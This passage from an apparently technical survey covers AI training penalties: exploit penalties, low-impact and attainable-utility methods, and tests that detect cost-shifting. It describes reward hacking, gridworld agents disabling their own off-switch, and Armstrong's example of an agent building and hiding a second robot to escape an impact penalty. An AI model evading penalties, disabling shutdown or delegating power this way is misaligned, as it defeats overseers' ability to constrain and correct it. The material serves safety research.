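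A designer can also set only an upper limit on the penalized quantity. *IR³* (2026) estimates which part of a learned reward comes from exploits, raises a penalty on that part when it exceeds a limit, and relaxes the penalty when it falls below. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also uses a one-sided penalty. It scores each response by how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with cheating, and lowers the training signal only for responses with above-average scores. If below-average scores raised the training signal, the model could benefit from suppressing the score itself.

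A target limits how far the optimizer will reduce the measured cost. In the earlier threshold example, requiring the model to do at most 8 units of work would leave 4 to the user, whereas a penalty above the threshold leaves all 20. But a hard target still gives the optimizer a reason to shift costs. A sparse autoencoder with unconstrained decoder norms can also meet any L1 target just by rescaling.

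A target also doesn't determine how the policy meets it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from a reference model limits the size of the policy's change but not its direction, because the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct. Anchoring entropy at its starting level, as SIREN does, removes the reward for unlimited randomness, but the policy can still replace varied strategies with varied wording. In three of Liu and colleagues' simulations, KL and entropy penalties only slightly affected the discovery of loopholes.

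### Penalizing changes the objective doesn't mention

A designer can try to keep everything outside the task as it was, instead of listing the quantities that might grow. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with a huge number of varied, well-chosen variables and counting an action as low-impact if it barely changes them. They also point out that the system must still have enough impact to be useful.

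Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze the ideal version, in which the machine keeps every unmentioned attribute constant. If the proxy equals the person's utility with those attributes at their current levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Suppose the recommendation system described earlier starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a utility of 18. Optimizing revenue and engagement quality raises utility to about 19.5 if diversity and well-being stay at 6, but lowers it to 14.1 if they are allowed to change.

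Their other remedy is to revise the proxy as optimization proceeds. At any moment, the proxy should include the attributes that add the most utility per unit of the shared resource, which in this example are the ones with the lowest values. Improving them is sure to help as long as the world stays close to its current state, so the person has to revise the proxy before the world changes too much.

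Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each revision, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the machine holds the others constant. In the example, a proxy of revenue and diversity brings both to 5.24. A proxy of engagement and well-being then brings both of those to 4.74, and utility reaches 19.97 out of a possible 20.

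These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. To hold attributes constant, the machine must recognize a large and probably unknown set of them, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider difficult. Revising the proxy requires a person who knows how much each attribute currently matters, and a machine that changes the world slowly and doesn't interfere with revisions. The machine must also be efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise the proxy. Without that assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the machine off immediately. Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties also revise the objective during training, but they respond to observed habits and have no such guarantee.

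### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid listing attributes by penalizing changes in what an agent could achieve. Breaking a machine in a factory, for instance, makes many possible goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designer had in mind. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random:

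$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total of auxiliary reward $i$ that the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward and the agent could collect 5 after doing nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck, lowers that total to 2, for a penalty of $0.6\lambda$. A harmless step that lowers it to 4.9 gets a penalty of $0.02\lambda$. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 10 changes neither penalty.

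Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small gridworld tasks with 30 random auxiliary rewards. An ordinary agent got a crate permanently stuck, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An AUP agent that could plan ahead avoided all the side effects in the tests, although a version without planning still disabled the switch. Changing the penalty's design created new problems:

| Change to the design | What the agent did |
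|---|---|
| Compare with the starting state | Blocked a pallet that was already moving toward a person |
| Compare with a world where the agent never acted | Rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put it back to break |
| Penalize only losses of ability | Disabled its off-switch |

The intact vase counted as a lasting change because it would have broken without the agent, so breaking it afterward reduced the penalty. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

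Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states based on Conway's Game of Life. They measured side effects by the damage to green cell patterns that the task reward ignored. With one auxiliary reward, which a network had learned from random exploration, AUP earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward in one task with 39% of its side effects. In another it removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it reduced them to 63% but earned less reward. A sweep of the coefficient in the easiest task gave these averages:

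| Final coefficient | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

At the highest coefficient, the agent stopped moving. Using four auxiliary rewards instead of one unexpectedly lowered the reward to 9.6 and raised the side-effect score to 3.77, so it did not make the penalty more reliable. AUP has since become part of larger designs, such as Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which ranks low impact alongside goals such as deference to people.

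### Acting through a second agent

AUP measures what the agent itself could do. Stuart Armstrong, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), argues that an agent can therefore avoid the penalty by building another agent. In Armstrong's example, a robot's goal is for someone to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters, which would make the robot very powerful, and AUP penalizes any change in how soon it could use one. To avoid the penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor so that it is always two moves from the nearest teleporter.

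If the robot can build a second robot from nearby materials, it has a better plan. It stays two moves from a teleporter during construction, so its own abilities don't change. It then does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing. The second robot goes straight to a teleporter and presses the button. The penalized term is the first robot's change in power, and the power has moved to the second robot, which the penalty doesn't cover.

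The plan works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If it could still order the second robot to use the teleporter, that ability would count as the first robot's own. Armstrong built the example by hand, so it shows which plan the objective favors, but not that training would find that plan.

Turner replied that the formal measure had stopped tracking the agent's real power, and considered this a design problem that a better definition could probably solve. Another commenter asked how free the second robot would be if it had to keep the first robot's abilities constant. Armstrong answered that this requirement constrained the second robot only mildly, and later argued that the robot might need no constraint beyond its first action.

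Turner then proposed using the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward, since any improvement in the agent's ability to do its task would show up in a measure of that ability. Critics objected that such a penalty works directly against the task. It also doesn't penalize breaking a vase if the vase has no bearing on the agent's reward. Armstrong added that doing nothing would still incur no penalty once a second agent existed, and that the first agent could hide building it by timing the work carefully.

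The penalty can also be based on the state of the world. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that it then makes no difference which agent caused a change. This works if the penalty compares the world with one where the first agent never acted, but that comparison also led the gridworld agent to put the vase back. Comparing one step at a time avoids the vase problem, but the first agent then incurs no penalty if it does nothing while the second one acts. Penalizing changes to a vast number of world variables may also prevent an agent from doing anything useful.

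### Tests that reveal a shift

The designer can test a penalty without training by changing the model in a way that preserves its outputs, such as halving a latent's activations and doubling its decoder direction, and then recomputing the penalty. If the penalty changes, an optimizer can lower it through this kind of transformation without changing the outputs. To find out whether that happened in training, the designer has to track the quantity that would grow, in this case the decoder norm. If the penalty stays the same, the test rules out only shifts through the transformation tested. It provides no evidence about substitutions or concentrations, which change the outputs.

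A designer can break the penalty down by measuring KL divergence for each token and each response, or by counting reasoning and answer tokens separately. Suppose two policies both average 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens, but ten tokens account for 5% of the total divergence in the first policy and 95% in the second. The breakdown shows that the second policy's divergence is concentrated in those ten tokens. Someone still has to read them, because they may be useful corrections, like the critical tokens in the addition experiments. An even breakdown is evidence against concentration only in the sampled outputs. If 3,000 independent responses contain no extreme change, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, but a system that answers a million requests a day could still produce up to a thousand responses with extreme changes.

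**A second measure that training never uses can help detect a shift.** If the measured cost falls while an independent measure of the same cost rises, a shift is likely. The run should be compared with one that has no penalty, since further training alone can change the second measure. A change in the mix of outputs can also change it, which the reweighting test on faithfulness was meant to check. If both measures fall, the reduction is more likely to be real, but both may miss the same problem. For example, a judge that reads only final answers can't detect that the reasoning has become unreadable.

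The same approach works for the task term. With the reward model alone, Baldo and colleagues' counseling score fell by 0.30 between its best checkpoint and the last part of training, while the reward model's score kept rising. The part of the benchmark that rates communication problems specific to AI fell by 0.77, but clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12. Breaking the score down this way helps a designer find what got worse, but the measure becomes less independent each time the designer uses it to choose a coefficient or a checkpoint.

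The designer can sweep the penalty coefficient by training at several values, including zero, and plotting the task score, the measured cost and the second measure. If the second measure suddenly rises at some coefficient while the measured cost drops, training has probably crossed a threshold like the one in the earlier example. Repeating the run with other random seeds helps rule out instability as the cause. A jump in the measured cost alone is weaker evidence, because a real trade-off between task score and cost can also produce one.

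A smooth curve doesn't rule out a shift, because some substitutions grow gradually. A shift that doesn't reduce task reward can also appear at the smallest positive coefficient, so the designer should compare the run at that coefficient with the run at zero. In the SafeLife sweep, side effects and task reward both fell steadily until the agent stopped moving, which is an ordinary trade-off.

A sweep can also show that a penalty isn't preventing the behavior it targets. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their simulated regulations by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the known loopholes even at a factor of 20.

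Sometimes the second measure moves in the wrong direction throughout the sweep. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a hidden bias from training data. In one experiment with 15,000 preference pairs, a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model caused more of the bias to transfer at every model capacity tested. A designer who tracked only that divergence could have mistaken the stronger penalty for the safer choice.
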